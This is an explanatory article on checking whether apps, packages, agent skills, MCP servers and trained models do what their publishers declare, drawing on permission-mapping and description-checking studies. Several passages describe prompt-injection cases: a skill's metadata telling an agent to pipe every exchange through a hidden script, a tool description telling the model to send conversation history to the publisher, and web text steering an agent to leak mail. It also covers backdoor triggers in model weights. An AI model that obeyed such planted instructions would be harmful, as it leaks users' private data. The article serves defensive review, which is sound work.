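# Checking whether an AI component's behaviour matches its declared purpose

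## What it means for a component to do what it says

Checking a component against its declaration is a software security task in which a reviewer compares what the publisher has written about the component with what it does. A component is any separately supplied part that someone installs or loads. The five kinds relevant here are mobile apps, software packages, agent skills, servers that offer tools to AI models, and trained models. The declaration is everything the publisher states about the component, including in sales text, a manifest file or a list of requested permissions.

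Most people who install such components never look inside them, so they rely on the declaration. By 2013, researchers were automating the comparison of declared and actual behaviour for Android apps. Agent skills are far newer. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates them to October 2025 and reports 98,380 in two public registries by January 2026.

### What publishers declare

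An Android app comes with two declarations, one enforced much more strictly than the other. The first is the manifest, a file inside the app. According to Android Developers' *App manifest overview*, an app must list there every permission it requests, such as permission to send text messages. The operating system enforces this list by blocking the app from any protected feature it lacks permission to use. The second declaration, shown to users in the store, consists of the publisher's description and answers to a form about data collection. Google tells developers that its review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of those answers, though it may act on discrepancies it notices. Users can remain uninformed even when the developer answers honestly. If a weather app sends the user's location to a server, uses it for one forecast and keeps nothing, the developer must enter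 this in the form, but Google does not show it on the store page.

A package is a bundle of code that programmers build into their own programs. Its declaration is usually just a name, a short description, a page of documentation and a list of the other packages it needs. The main registries for JavaScript and Python packages don't ask for a list of permissions.

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer through tools. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that the agent loads to perform a kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires each skill to have a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. Optional fields can state requirements such as network access, or list tools approved in advance to run, though support for that list varies between agents. An official validator checks the header's syntax and the naming rules, but not whether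 the description is true.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. In *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Publishers can add annotations, such as a read-only label. A post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) stresses that annotations are only hints, since a server can still delete files through a tool labelled read-only. The post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. By that distinction, the Android permission list is a contract and almost every other declaration discussed here is a hint.

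A trained model usually comes with a model card, a document in which the developer sets out intended uses, training data and test results. Readers have only the developer's word that the card matches the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

### What drives the behaviour

An app or package's behaviour comes from its code. A skill's behaviour also comes from its written instructions, which the agent follows much as a processor follows code. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) therefore write a skill as s = (M, C, I), with metadata M, code C and instructions I. Metadata counts as declaration, while code and instructions count as behaviour. They classify text by its function, whichever file holds it, so a header line that tells the agent to invoke the skill every time belongs to I. In one real case they found, the publisher presented a skill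 as a messaging integration but used its metadata file to instruct the agent to use the skill for all user questions and silently pass every exchange through a background script.

Some of this text also reaches the model before anyone asks for a skill. According to Agent Skills, an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup.

A trained model's behaviour is encoded in its weights, which are numbers, rather than in readable code. The program that runs the model is ordinary software and can stay the same whatever the model has learned. Interpretability researchers try to recover something legible from the numbers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early comparison by Elhage and colleagues, who likened this work to turning compiled programs back into readable source code.

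For now, reviewers learn a model's behaviour mostly by running it, because researchers cannot yet fully explain how models work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its priorities from a full account of how models work to research likely to help safety now or within 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful. His working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, a reviewer would still have to use that understanding to work out everything the model will do.

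### Declared and actual behaviour as sets

Let D be the set of things that the declaration attributes to the component, and A the set of things that the component actually does. The two can differ in either direction:

- A − D is undeclared behaviour: the component does it and the declaration does not mention it.
- D − A is the set of unfulfilled declarations: the publisher claims or requests it, and the code never does or needs it.

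Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a study from Fudan University, illustrate the problem with a weather tool. The description offers a weather query and nothing else. The code fetches the weather, but it also saves the queried city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query in an analytics event. Written out:

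- D = {return the weather for a city}
- A = {return the weather for a city, store the city, update the user profile, send an analytics event}
- A − D = {store the city, update the user profile, send an analytics event}
- D − A = ∅, the empty set

The developer may have wanted the history for harmless recommendations, but the description, which users read and models use to choose tools, omits the fact that the tool keeps a record.

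Both differences can be non-empty at once. On one real server, Shi and colleagues found a tool that is described as providing local weather forecasts but whose code looks up exchange rates. Here A − D = {look up an exchange rate} and D − A = {return a forecast}.

The result depends on how finely the reviewer divides behaviour into items. Wu and colleagues use a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities, such as "outbound HTTP" (sending a web request) and writing a file. In that vocabulary, a weather lookup already implies outbound HTTP, and the analytics event falls under the same capability, so only the file writing would remain in A − D. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their data-flow tracing, which records the type of destination but not which host receives the data. A coarse vocabulary makes the comparison mechanical and easy to audit, but it misses gaps like the undeclared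 analytics event.

Definitions also differ on what counts as a deviation. Wu and colleagues count any difference between D and A. Shi and colleagues separate a tool's function, which must match the description exactly, from its side effects, which need only stay within what the publisher disclosed. If a publisher warns that a tool may write files but the tool never does, it still passes their test.

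### Which gaps carry the risk

Undeclared behaviour is usually the security problem, because users and platforms have agreed only to what the component declares. Wu and colleagues say that a skill that silently reads passwords is more dangerous than one with a missing feature.

When a component doesn't do something it declares, it often wastes time, as when an agent picks a weather tool and gets a currency quote. But when the declaration is a permission request, the component gets access it doesn't need. This breaks the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its job requires. Anyone who later takes over the component, or a publisher who ships a changed version, can then use the extra access.

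An unfulfilled declaration is itself dangerous, however, when it promises a safeguard. Shi and colleagues describe a trading tool whose publisher promises a confirmation prompt before each order, but whose code submits orders without one. The set D − A contains one item, "ask the user first", and omitting that step could cost the user money. A reviewer who ranks findings by direction alone would rank this one too low.

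### Gaps without malice, and harm without a gap

Gaps are common. The two groups' surveys found them in roughly a tenth of MCP tools and four-fifths of skills. Most probably have ordinary causes. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or add features over several releases until the old summary no longer fits. Another may start from a template and leave in permissions that only the template's example needed. Unfinished features and routine usage tracking also produce gaps. So can the Python toolkit for MCP, because if a developer writes no description for a tool, the toolkit shows the model the function's docstring, a note that programmers write mainly for one another.

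A malicious component and a poorly documented one can show the same gap between declared and actual behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe a skill that is presented as a calculator but contains code that gives an outsider control of the user's machine. Comparing the set of declared behaviours with the set of actual ones would show one undeclared network connection, the same result as for an undocumented crash reporter. Liu and colleagues also note that a program may read environment variables, the settings supplied by its surroundings, for ordinary configuration or as the first step in a theft. Wu and colleagues sort gaps by likely intent, but they base the label on evidence in the files and make no claim about the developer's state of mind. A gap therefore gives the reviewer a reason to ask what the behaviour is for and where the data goes.

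A component can also match its declaration and still do harm. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026) describes another weather tool, whose code does fetch the weather. The tool's description also tells the model to include the user's full conversation history, supposedly to personalise the forecast. The model complies, and the history goes to the publisher's server. Comparing the description with the code would reveal little wrong, because the description states the request openly. The sorting rule that Wu and colleagues use for skills would work better here, because it treats a sentence that directs the model as behaviour.

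Declarations can also all be accurate and still leave out what happens when tools are combined. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone. But Model Context Protocol explains that if an agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send data out in the same session, a stranger's text can steer the model into reading private mail and passing it on.

### Reading the component and running it

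Reviewers have two ways to find out what a component actually does. Static analysis examines the component without running it. It can cover code that seldom runs, but it is less reliable when the code is obfuscated or when what it calls is determined only at run time. Dynamic analysis runs the component in a controlled environment and records its effects, such as files written and connections opened. This gives direct evidence, but only for the inputs and conditions the tester tried.

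Liu and colleagues used both static screening and test runs. Static screening of their 98,380 skills found 4,287 with suspicious patterns. They ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 showed at least one suspicious effect. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of the 762 as malicious. That is about 4% of the skills flagged by static screening and about 21% of those that also showed suspicious effects when run. The researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills, so it is unknown how many malicious ones the screening missed.

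A backdoor is deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or condition its maker chose. Suppose a script uploads files only on the first day of a 30-day month. A tester who runs it on ten independently chosen days has a 71% chance of never seeing an upload, since (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.71. Static analysis might well find the date check in the script, but a trojaned model has its backdoor in its weights, so there is no such line of code to find. If the trigger is a single word out of 50,000, a thousand random one-word prompts have only about a 2% chance of including it.

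### Counting a checker's errors

Any checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a component whose code is inconsistent with its description, whether or not anyone meant harm, or it can flag a component that is consistent. Shi and colleagues tested their checker, which uses a language model to compare descriptions with code, on 400 hand-labelled pairs of description and code.

| | Truly inconsistent | Truly consistent | Total |
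| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| Passed | 5 | 195 | 200 |
| Total | 197 | 203 | 400 |

Recall is the share of truly bad components that the checker flags: 192 of 197, or 97.5%. Precision is the share of flagged components that are truly bad: 192 of 200, or 96%. The false-positive rate is the share of good components that the checker wrongly flags, here 8 of 203, or 3.9%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

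F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 96.7%. F1 drops when either precision or recall is low. When Shi and colleagues asked the language model only whether the description and code agree, precision stayed at 96%, but recall fell to 47% and F1 to 63%.

Those figures need some care because the researchers sampled 200 pairs that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, whereas it flagged only 1,907 of the 17,030 pairs in the full collection. This kind of sampling distorts recall but not precision. If 5 in 200 of the passed pairs are really inconsistent, then so are about 378 of the 15,123 passed pairs in the collection, compared with some 1,831 correctly flagged. Recall over the whole collection would then be nearer 83%, though with only five misses to go on, anything from about 68% to 92% is plausible. The false-positive rate would fall to about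 0.5%. The base rate, the share of bad components among all those under review, is 49% in the sample and perhaps 13% in the collection.

### The order of work

Permissions come first because their D and A are easiest to write down. The manifest supplies D, and static analysis can produce A. Store descriptions are harder because the reviewer has to extract D from prose. Packages may have hardly any D to extract, so the reviewer looks instead for code that doesn't belong in them. Skills and tool servers come next, and their text can be both declaration and behaviour.

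The reviewer then runs the component to test what static analysis suggested and catch some of what it missed. Trained models need separate tests for hidden triggers, with one set for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and another for language models. The reviewer then has to decide how far to trust a clean result, given proofs that no perfect checker exists, and estimate how often the checker errs on the components it will check in practice. Approval comes last and applies to only one version of the component, so the reviewer has to repeat the process after an update.

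## Comparing requested permissions with what the code needs

An Android app's manifest lists the permissions its publisher requests, and the calls in the app's code determine which permissions it needs. The app is overprivileged if the manifest lists at least one permission that none of those calls need.

A reviewer can read the permissions an app requests straight from its manifest. To work out which permissions its code needs, the reviewer has to know which ones Android requires for each call, and in 2011 Google had documented only a small part of this. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out most of the rest by experiment and used the results to build Stowaway, a tool that finds apps that request more permissions than they need.

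### How Android checks a permission

Android 2.2, the version studied, defined 134 permissions. Some control API calls that could annoy the user but do no harm, such as changing the wallpaper. Others, which Android labels "dangerous", control API calls that can spend money or collect private information. Android grants the most powerful permissions only to apps that the phone's manufacturer has signed or installed.

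Apps use the phone's features through the Android API, a large library of methods that any app can call. When an app calls a protected method, the library passes the request to a separate system process, which checks that the app has the required permission before carrying out the request. The app's code can't skip this check because the check runs in a different process. For a few permissions, including internet access, the Linux kernel checks instead.

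Developers usually notice a missing permission because the app fails when it makes a call that needs it. An extra permission causes no failure, so it can stay in the manifest for years, available to anyone who takes over the app.

### Building the map

Google's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 methods, and six of those entries disagreed with what the researchers saw in tests. Android's permission checks were scattered through the system's code, with no central list to copy. Felt and colleagues therefore built the map in four steps:

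1. They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check as it happened.
2. They ran Randoop, a program that generates tests by calling methods in random sequences and feeding the results of successful calls into later ones. This covered 60% of the API's methods.
3. They wrote a second test generator for methods that Randoop couldn't call properly. A person could edit its tests, for example to put calls in the order that Android expects.
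4. They confirmed the entries by running each test with and without the permission. If the call failed without it and succeeded with it, the entry was right.

The last step identified cases where a check was matched to the wrong call in the log, or where the permission depended on the arguments. The researchers also tested shared databases that hold data such as contacts, and the messages that apps and the system send one another.

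The tests covered 85% of the API's 16,732 methods and found 1,259 that check permissions, sixteen times as many as Google had documented. Coverage was close to complete in classes where at least one method checks a permission. But the researchers wrote no further tests for packages where Randoop triggered no permission checks, so the map could be missing protected methods in those packages.

### From the map to a verdict

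Stowaway disassembles a compiled app, lists its API calls and looks each one up in the map. It adds the permissions for any protected databases and messages that the app appears to use. The result is N, which Stowaway compares with the manifest.

Take an invented app whose code does four things:

| What the code does | Permission needed |
| --- | --- |
| Shows a web page inside the app | INTERNET |
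| Reads the contacts database | READ_CONTACTS |
| Asks the phone's camera app to take a picture | none |
| Reads a system setting | none |

Its manifest requests five permissions:

- R = {INTERNET, READ_CONTACTS, CAMERA, WRITE_SETTINGS, ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION}
- N = {INTERNET, READ_CONTACTS}
- R − N = {CAMERA, WRITE_SETTINGS, ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION}

The app doesn't need CAMERA, because the phone's camera app takes the picture under its own permission. Among apps that requested CAMERA needlessly, 81% were handing the job to the camera app in this way. The developer probably added WRITE_SETTINGS because other methods in the same class change settings and do need it.

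The location warning might be false. If the embedded web page asks for the phone's location, the app needs a location permission even though the request isn't in the app's code. Felt and colleagues found a false warning of this kind when they checked Stowaway's output by hand.

### What Stowaway found

Felt and colleagues ran Stowaway on 940 apps from Google's app store and found that about a third were overprivileged. More than half of these had just one unneeded permission, and only 6% had more than four. The researchers concluded that most developers tried to request the right permissions but got some wrong. Some had confused permissions with similar names, such as those for network state and Wi-Fi state. Others had copied bad advice from message boards or left in a permission that only their tests used.

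Some developers may have deliberately requested extra permissions at the start, though, because Android wouldn't automatically install an update that requested new ones.

To check Stowaway, Felt and colleagues picked 40 of the apps at random. Stowaway had reported 42 unneeded permissions across 18 of them. Manual review confirmed 39 of the 42, a precision of 93%. The researchers call the other 7% of warnings a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of needed permissions that were wrongly flagged. They reviewed only the flagged apps, so Stowaway's recall is unknown.

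### Where the errors come from

If Stowaway misses something that needs a permission, N is too small and the tool gives a false warning. Gaps in the map caused all three false warnings in the manual review. One involved the web page that requested a location, and the other two involved apps that ran shell commands that need a permission but weren't in the map.

Reflection, a Java feature that lets a program look up a method by name while it runs, can have the same effect. Static analysis can often trace the method when its name is a fixed string in the code, but often can't when the program builds the name from something known only at run time. Of 900 apps that Felt and colleagues analysed automatically, 61% used reflection to make API calls, and 105 contained calls that Stowaway could neither identify nor rule out. Stowaway flagged 53% of those 105 apps, compared with 31% of the apps that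 used no reflection. The researchers suspect that the difference is partly due to false warnings and partly due to developers who write complicated code making more mistakes with permissions.

Native code, which is compiled for the processor instead of for Android's virtual machine, can't call the system API directly. It has to go through Java code, which Stowaway can read. But it can open an internet connection by itself. An app that connects only in this way needs the INTERNET permission, and a tool that reads only the Java side would probably report it as unneeded. Native methods also made the map harder to build, because they often crashed when a test gave them invalid inputs. They account for about a third of the API methods that the tests didn't cover.

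N can also be too large, and then Stowaway misses real overprivilege. It counts calls in code that can never run. It also can't distinguish reading a shared database from writing to it, so it treats the permissions for both as needed. If the invented app had requested WRITE_CONTACTS too, Stowaway would not have flagged that permission. Stowaway is designed to compute the largest set of permissions the app might need, so that a permission outside the set is very likely unnecessary.

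### An app can pass and still misuse its access

The comparison shows whether an app uses a permission, but not what for. Suppose a weather app requests location and internet access, fetches the local forecast, and also sends the user's location to an advertiser that its description never mentions. The app requests both permissions and its code needs both, so R − N is empty. R − N would be empty even without the forecast feature, because sending the location to the advertiser also needs both permissions. A publisher can therefore hide behaviour from this test by requesting the permissions that the hidden code uses.

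To find misuse, the reviewer has to compare the calls with a statement of what the app is for. CHABADA, a later tool, does this with store descriptions and reuses Felt and colleagues' map to identify the sensitive calls.

### What has changed since 2011

Both the permissions and the apps kept changing. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), Wei, Gomez and colleagues counted 103 permissions in the April 2009 version of Android and 165 in the December 2011 version, so a map for one version goes out of date. They also followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions and found that a growing share of the apps was overprivileged, with an overall figure of 44.8%. The figure was 66% for pre-installed apps, which users usually could not remove.

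Since Android 6.0 (2015), apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running, and users can refuse. Apps must still list these permissions in the manifest, but if the code never asks for one, the app never gets it, so an unneeded entry is less serious than it was in 2011. A reviewer now has to check both the manifest and what the code asks for at run time. The percentages from 2011 and 2012 predate this change and shouldn't be read as estimates for today's apps.

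### MCP servers have no list to compare

Neither MCP servers nor agent skills have a direct equivalent of the Android permission list. The nearest things to it work quite differently:

| Component | Nearest thing to a permission list | What happens if the publisher leaves an item out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android app | Permissions in the manifest | Android blocks the protected call |
| MCP server | Annotations on each tool | Clients should assume the worst, but nothing stops the server's code |
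| Agent skill | The `allowed-tools` field | In Claude Code, the agent can still use the tool under the user's normal settings |

The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 has no field for the files, network addresses or system functions that a tool needs. Publishers can add four yes-or-no annotations: whether the tool changes anything, whether a change may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a publisher gives none, the client should assume that the tool may make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. Many servers come without annotations. A reviewer who treated these defaults as the requested permissions would find a harmless lookup tool overprivileged just because its publisher left the fields blank.

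The protocol does have another kind of permission. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes scopes such as `files:read`, which limit what a client may do on a server but not what the server's code may do on the user's computer. This authorization system is optional, and the specification tells developers not to use it for servers that run as local processes and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds no permission list, and it schedules the removal of Roots, a feature that lets clients tell servers which folders to work in.

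A local server usually runs as an ordinary program with all the access its user has. Its developer decides whether it checks anything. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that some servers make no authorisation checks at all, while many check once and then reuse the result, even if someone else makes the next call.

Even without a list of requested permissions, a reviewer can estimate which permissions a server needs if its code is available. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned 2,562 MCP applications for sensitive calls and sorted the calls by the resource they touch. They found network calls in 1,438 applications (56%), calls to system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%) and file calls in 613 (24%). The scanner skipped code from other packages, so the true numbers may be higher. A web search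 tool needs network access, so these figures don't measure overprivilege, which can only be found by comparing the permissions an application requests with those it needs.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, designed an Android-style manifest to supply the missing list of permissions for MCP servers, and a program that generates one from a server's source code. They sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. A second program can then enforce the manifest while the server runs.

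Such a manifest helps contain a server, but it can't reveal overprivilege by itself. The generator derives R from the code, so R − N is empty unless the generator makes a mistake. If the code uploads private files, a correct manifest will include permission to read files and use the network. Someone who knows what the server is for still has to check whether it should have the listed permissions.

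An agent can also have access to whole tools it doesn't need. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, and most programs that connect agents to servers give users no easy way to enable only some of a server's tools. A reviewer can find the excess by comparing the tools the agent has with those the job needs. The result can change whenever a server adds tools, because nearly all of these programs enable new ones automatically.

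### Skills and the problem of prose

In the Agent Skills specification, the only field resembling a permission list is `allowed-tools`, an optional list of pre-approved tools. A typical entry, `Bash(git:*)`, covers any command to the version-control program Git.

Unlike an Android manifest, which limits what an app can do, this field adds to what an agent can do without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent may use the listed tools without the user's approval during the turn that invokes the skill. It can still call every other tool, subject to the user's normal permission settings. A separate field, `disallowed-tools`, removes tools while the skill is active, but it is not part of the shared specification.

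A version of the overprivilege test still works on `allowed-tools`. Suppose a skill only summarises uncommitted changes, which requires just `git diff`. If its publisher lists `Bash(git:*)`, the agent can also run `git push` and send work to a remote server without asking. The reviewer should ask for a narrower entry. Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access this way, and advises users to review the field before running Claude Code on a project that contains skills.

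Finding N is harder. For a skill's scripts, a reviewer can map calls to capabilities, as Wu and colleagues do with their list of 29. An agent's tools are also a finite set, so mapping each tool call to a permission is easy. The difficulty is predicting which tool calls the instructions will lead to. "Tidy up the project folder" could lead an agent to move files, delete them or write a shell script, depending on the model, the user's request and what is in the folder. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, whose calls are fixed in code where a reviewer can find them before anything runs, with MCP, where the model chooses which tools to call.

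A reviewer could run the skill many times and log the agent's tool calls, much as Felt and colleagues logged permission checks, but the log would cover only those runs. Stowaway overestimates what an app needs where its analysis is uncertain, so a requested permission outside its estimate is probably unnecessary. A log of test runs underestimates what the skill needs, so the agent may still need a requested tool that never appears in the log when it handles the next user's request.

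## Judging an app's behaviour against its store description

A reviewer can compare an app's behaviour with its store description to catch misuse of a permission the app needs, such as a weather app sending the user's location to an advertiser. Researchers have automated this comparison in two main ways. A tool can search the description for a sentence that explains a permission, or it can compare the app with others that claim the same purpose.

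### Searching for an explanation

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool that takes an app's description and a permission and picks out any sentences that give a reason for the permission. A plain keyword search does this badly. A search for "contact" would match "Contact me if there is a bad translation", which has nothing to do with the user's address book, and would miss an offer to share something with friends by email, which implies reading the contacts without using the word.

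WHYPER relies on grammar and on Android's documentation:

1. For each permission, the researchers drew up a graph of the resource it protects, related resources and the actions an app can take on them. For the permission to read contacts, the related resources include phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays.
2. A parser turns each sentence of the description into a tree of actions and the things they act on.
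3. WHYPER searches the tree for the protected resource or a synonym. If it finds neither, it tries the related resources.
4. When it finds one, it checks whether a nearby action in the tree matches an action in the graph. If so, it accepts the sentence as an explanation.

One app's description advertises sharing a yoga exercise with friends "via Email and SMS". The sentence doesn't mention contacts, so WHYPER searches it for related resources and finds "email". It then checks the verb "share", which its dictionary rates as close to "send", and classifies the sentence as a reason to read contacts.

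The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 apps that requested permission to read contacts, read the calendar or record audio. They read all 9,953 sentences in the apps' descriptions and marked 763 as explaining one of these permissions. WHYPER picked 751 sentences and was right about 622, so its precision was 82.8% (622/751) and its recall was 81.5% (622/763). Keyword search had slightly higher recall, but its precision was about 42 percentage points lower. For the contacts permission alone, keyword search produced 265 false matches and WHYPER produced 18.

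These figures measure how well WHYPER finds explanations, not how well it finds bad apps. In a security check, a wrongly accepted sentence makes a permission look justified, so the reviewer may miss a problem. WHYPER accepted "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to record audio, although the feature only needs existing recordings. A missed explanation causes a false alarm. WHYPER missed a sentence about blowing into the microphone to put out a candle, because nothing in Android's documentation connects blowing with recording.

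Even with perfect matching, the reviewer would still have to trust the publisher's description. Pandita and colleagues do not try to detect lies, and they note that malware can hide eavesdropping in a voice notes app, which has a good reason to use the microphone. They also expected WHYPER to fail for internet access, which nearly every app uses without mentioning it.

### Language models as readers

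Later tools need less hand-built knowledge of each permission. *Harnessing Language Models to Analyze Android App Permission Fidelity* (Tamrakar, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) argues that older methods struggle because descriptions are imprecise, ambiguous or incomplete, and uses large language models instead. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026), a study of mobile medical apps, follows this approach. The researchers trained a language model on 24,724 sentences from app descriptions, which people had labelled with the permissions a reader could reasonably infer. The model predicts the set P of permissions that a new description supports, and the researchers subtract P from R, the set of permissions that the app's manifest requests.

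Take an invented blood-pressure diary whose description offers calendar reminders and photos of the monitor's display:

- R = {calendar, camera, contacts}
- P = {calendar, camera}
- R − P = {contacts}

Stowaway would report the contacts permission only if the app's code didn't need it. The model in *Bad Diagnosis* reports it because the description gives no reason for it, whatever the code does. The two results are more useful together, because if the code needs the permission and the description doesn't explain it, the reviewer should find out what the code does with the contacts. However, the model covers only 16 permissions, so it can't find a gap in any other.

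It isn't clear that language models have solved the problem of interpreting descriptions. *Quantifying Privacy Risk of Mobile Apps as Textual Entailment Using Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can decide if a description implies that a permission is necessary, and reports performance "far from ideal". Even a perfect reader can't find an explanation that the publisher never wrote. Yu, Luo and colleagues found that comparing only descriptions with permissions gave many false positives, so they added the app's privacy policy and its code. Liu and Xiao (2025) also address the many behaviours that descriptions leave unexplained, by combining program analysis with a language model.

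### Comparing an app with its peers

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) presents CHABADA, a tool that assumes apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly and looks for the ones that don't. It doesn't need the publisher to explain anything in particular.

1. The researchers collected popular free apps from Google's store in 2013. They dropped those with very short English descriptions or no sensitive API calls, which left 22,521.
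2. A topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur together, found 30 topics in the descriptions. Each app received weights for up to four of them.
3. A clustering algorithm grouped apps with similar topic weights. The best fit was 32 clusters.
4. CHABADA listed the sensitive API calls in each app's code, using Felt and colleagues' permission map.
5. For each cluster, a one-class classifier learned which calls were usual. This kind of classifier needs examples of only one class, here ordinary apps, and treats anything too different as an outlier.

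The store description of London Restaurants Bars & Pubs +, for example, offers restaurant search, maps and directions. The topic model gave it a weight of 59.8% for "navigation and travel", 19.9% for "food and recipes" and 14.0% for "travel", and the clustering placed the app among 1,273 navigation and travel apps. Those apps normally use the internet and the phone's location, so the same calls in London Restaurants weren't unusual. But the app also called `getAccountsByType()`, `getDeviceId()` and `getLine1Number()`, which return the user's accounts, the device's identifier and the phone number. These calls were uncommon in the cluster, so the classifier marked the app as an outlier. Gorla and colleagues found that it was sending this information, along with the location, to an advertising service that the description didn't mention.

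One of the researchers examined the five highest-ranked outliers in each cluster, 160 apps in all, to see whether outliers were worth a reviewer's time. The researcher judged 42 (26%) malicious, meaning that they did something undisclosed against the user's interests, 20 (13%) dubious and 98 (61%) benign. A benign app took about two minutes to assess and the others up to five, so the whole job would take roughly eight hours. Finding 42 malicious apps in that time is worthwhile for a reviewer with thousands to check, although a second assessor might have classified some apps differently.

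The researchers also tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps, without training it on any malware. They repeated the test with other ways of grouping the apps:

| Grouping | Malware flagged | Benign apps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By topics in the description | 56% | 16% |
| By store category | 47% | 16% |
| None | 24% | 15% |

Grouping apps by description more than doubled the share of malware flagged, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most alarms were still false. In an average run, CHABADA flagged about 450 apps, of which 97 were malware. The malware samples came without descriptions, but many were altered copies of legitimate apps, so the researchers used descriptions from matching apps in the store. The 56% detection rate therefore mostly shows how well CHABADA catches tampered copies of legitimate apps. CHABADA may do worse on malware whose maker wrote a description to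 match its behaviour.

### The improved version

Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*, gave rare calls more influence than common ones. The weight of a call *a* is

W(a) = log(N / df(a))

where N is the number of apps in the cluster and df(a) is the number that make the call. Suppose a cluster holds 200 torch apps, of which 160 read the device's identifier and two read the contacts. With natural logarithms, reading the identifier has a weight of log(200/160) ≈ 0.2 and reading the contacts has a weight of log(200/2) ≈ 4.6.

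The new version scores each app by its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, using these weights. It removes the outliers before training the malware classifier so that they don't distort the classifier's model of ordinary behaviour. With these changes and better-tuned settings, CHABADA flagged 74% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 11%, or 81% at a rate of 19%.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Kuznetsov and colleagues removed outliers from the benign apps they used for both training and testing, so the 11% leaves out the unusual benign apps most likely to cause false alarms. They put such apps in a "grey area", suspicious but unclassified, and in practice someone would still have to review them.

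### When bad behaviour is normal

Gorla and colleagues assume that users would accept what most apps in a well-kept store do. This assumption fails in their own results, where CHABADA flagged two poker apps, Mr. Will's Stud Poker and Mr. Will's Draw Poker, for not collecting sensitive information. Many other apps in their cluster contained advertising code that did collect it.

The later weighting should make that mistake less common, because lacking a call that most of its peers make now counts little against an app. But it doesn't help detect tracking by those peers. In the torch example, reading the device's identifier adds almost nothing to an app's score, since four-fifths of the cluster does it. If the whole cluster did it, the weight would be log(1) = 0 and the tracking would have no effect on the comparison. The training data makes this more likely, because all the apps were free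 and many depended on advertising.

Honest apps with unusual features have the opposite problem. CHABADA flagged SoundCloud for recording audio, although its description explains that users can record and share their own music. It also flagged Llama, which reads the user's location and calendar so that it can silence the phone at work or in meetings. Checking whether the description explains the behaviour would suit these apps better, because their publishers did explain it. CHABADA grouped other honest apps with the wrong peers, such as Hamster Life, a game about training a pet, which it placed among religious wallpapers.

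A more detailed record of behaviour removes some of the ambiguity. *AnFlo* (Demissie, Ceccato and Shar, 2018) compares data flows instead of single calls, using taint analysis to trace sensitive data from where the code reads it to where the code sends it. In an example travel app, one flow runs from GPS to the internet and another from contacts to text messages. AnFlo checks whether each flow is common among trusted apps on the same topic. After learning from 11,796 apps, it led the researchers to two previously unknown vulnerable apps among 596 new ones, but it found anomalies in only six of 18 malicious apps.

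AnFlo still depends on its trusted apps being trustworthy. Anyone using peer comparison should therefore check what counts as normal in each cluster before looking at the outliers, and decide which behaviours are unacceptable no matter how many apps share them.

### Checking what publishers declare about data

Store forms about data are easier to check than prose descriptions because developers have to choose from a fixed list. Google's Data Safety form has 14 categories and 38 types of data, according to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), and it separates data the app collects from data it shares with third parties. Apple's privacy labels serve a similar purpose, and developers fill in both themselves. Several studies from 2026 report that most of these declarations are wrong or incomplete, but the studies differ widely in what they count as evidence.

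*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared Data Safety entries with privacy policies and found discrepancies for 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. Both documents are declarations, so comparing them can't show which is wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the games shared a policy with another game, and a policy written for 20 games will list data that a given game never handles.

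The researchers then searched the games' code for potential accesses to sensitive data. Data Safety entries covered only 36.4% of those they found, and privacy policies covered 66.8%. The accesses are only potential because code that can read the user's location may never run, or may keep the result on the phone.

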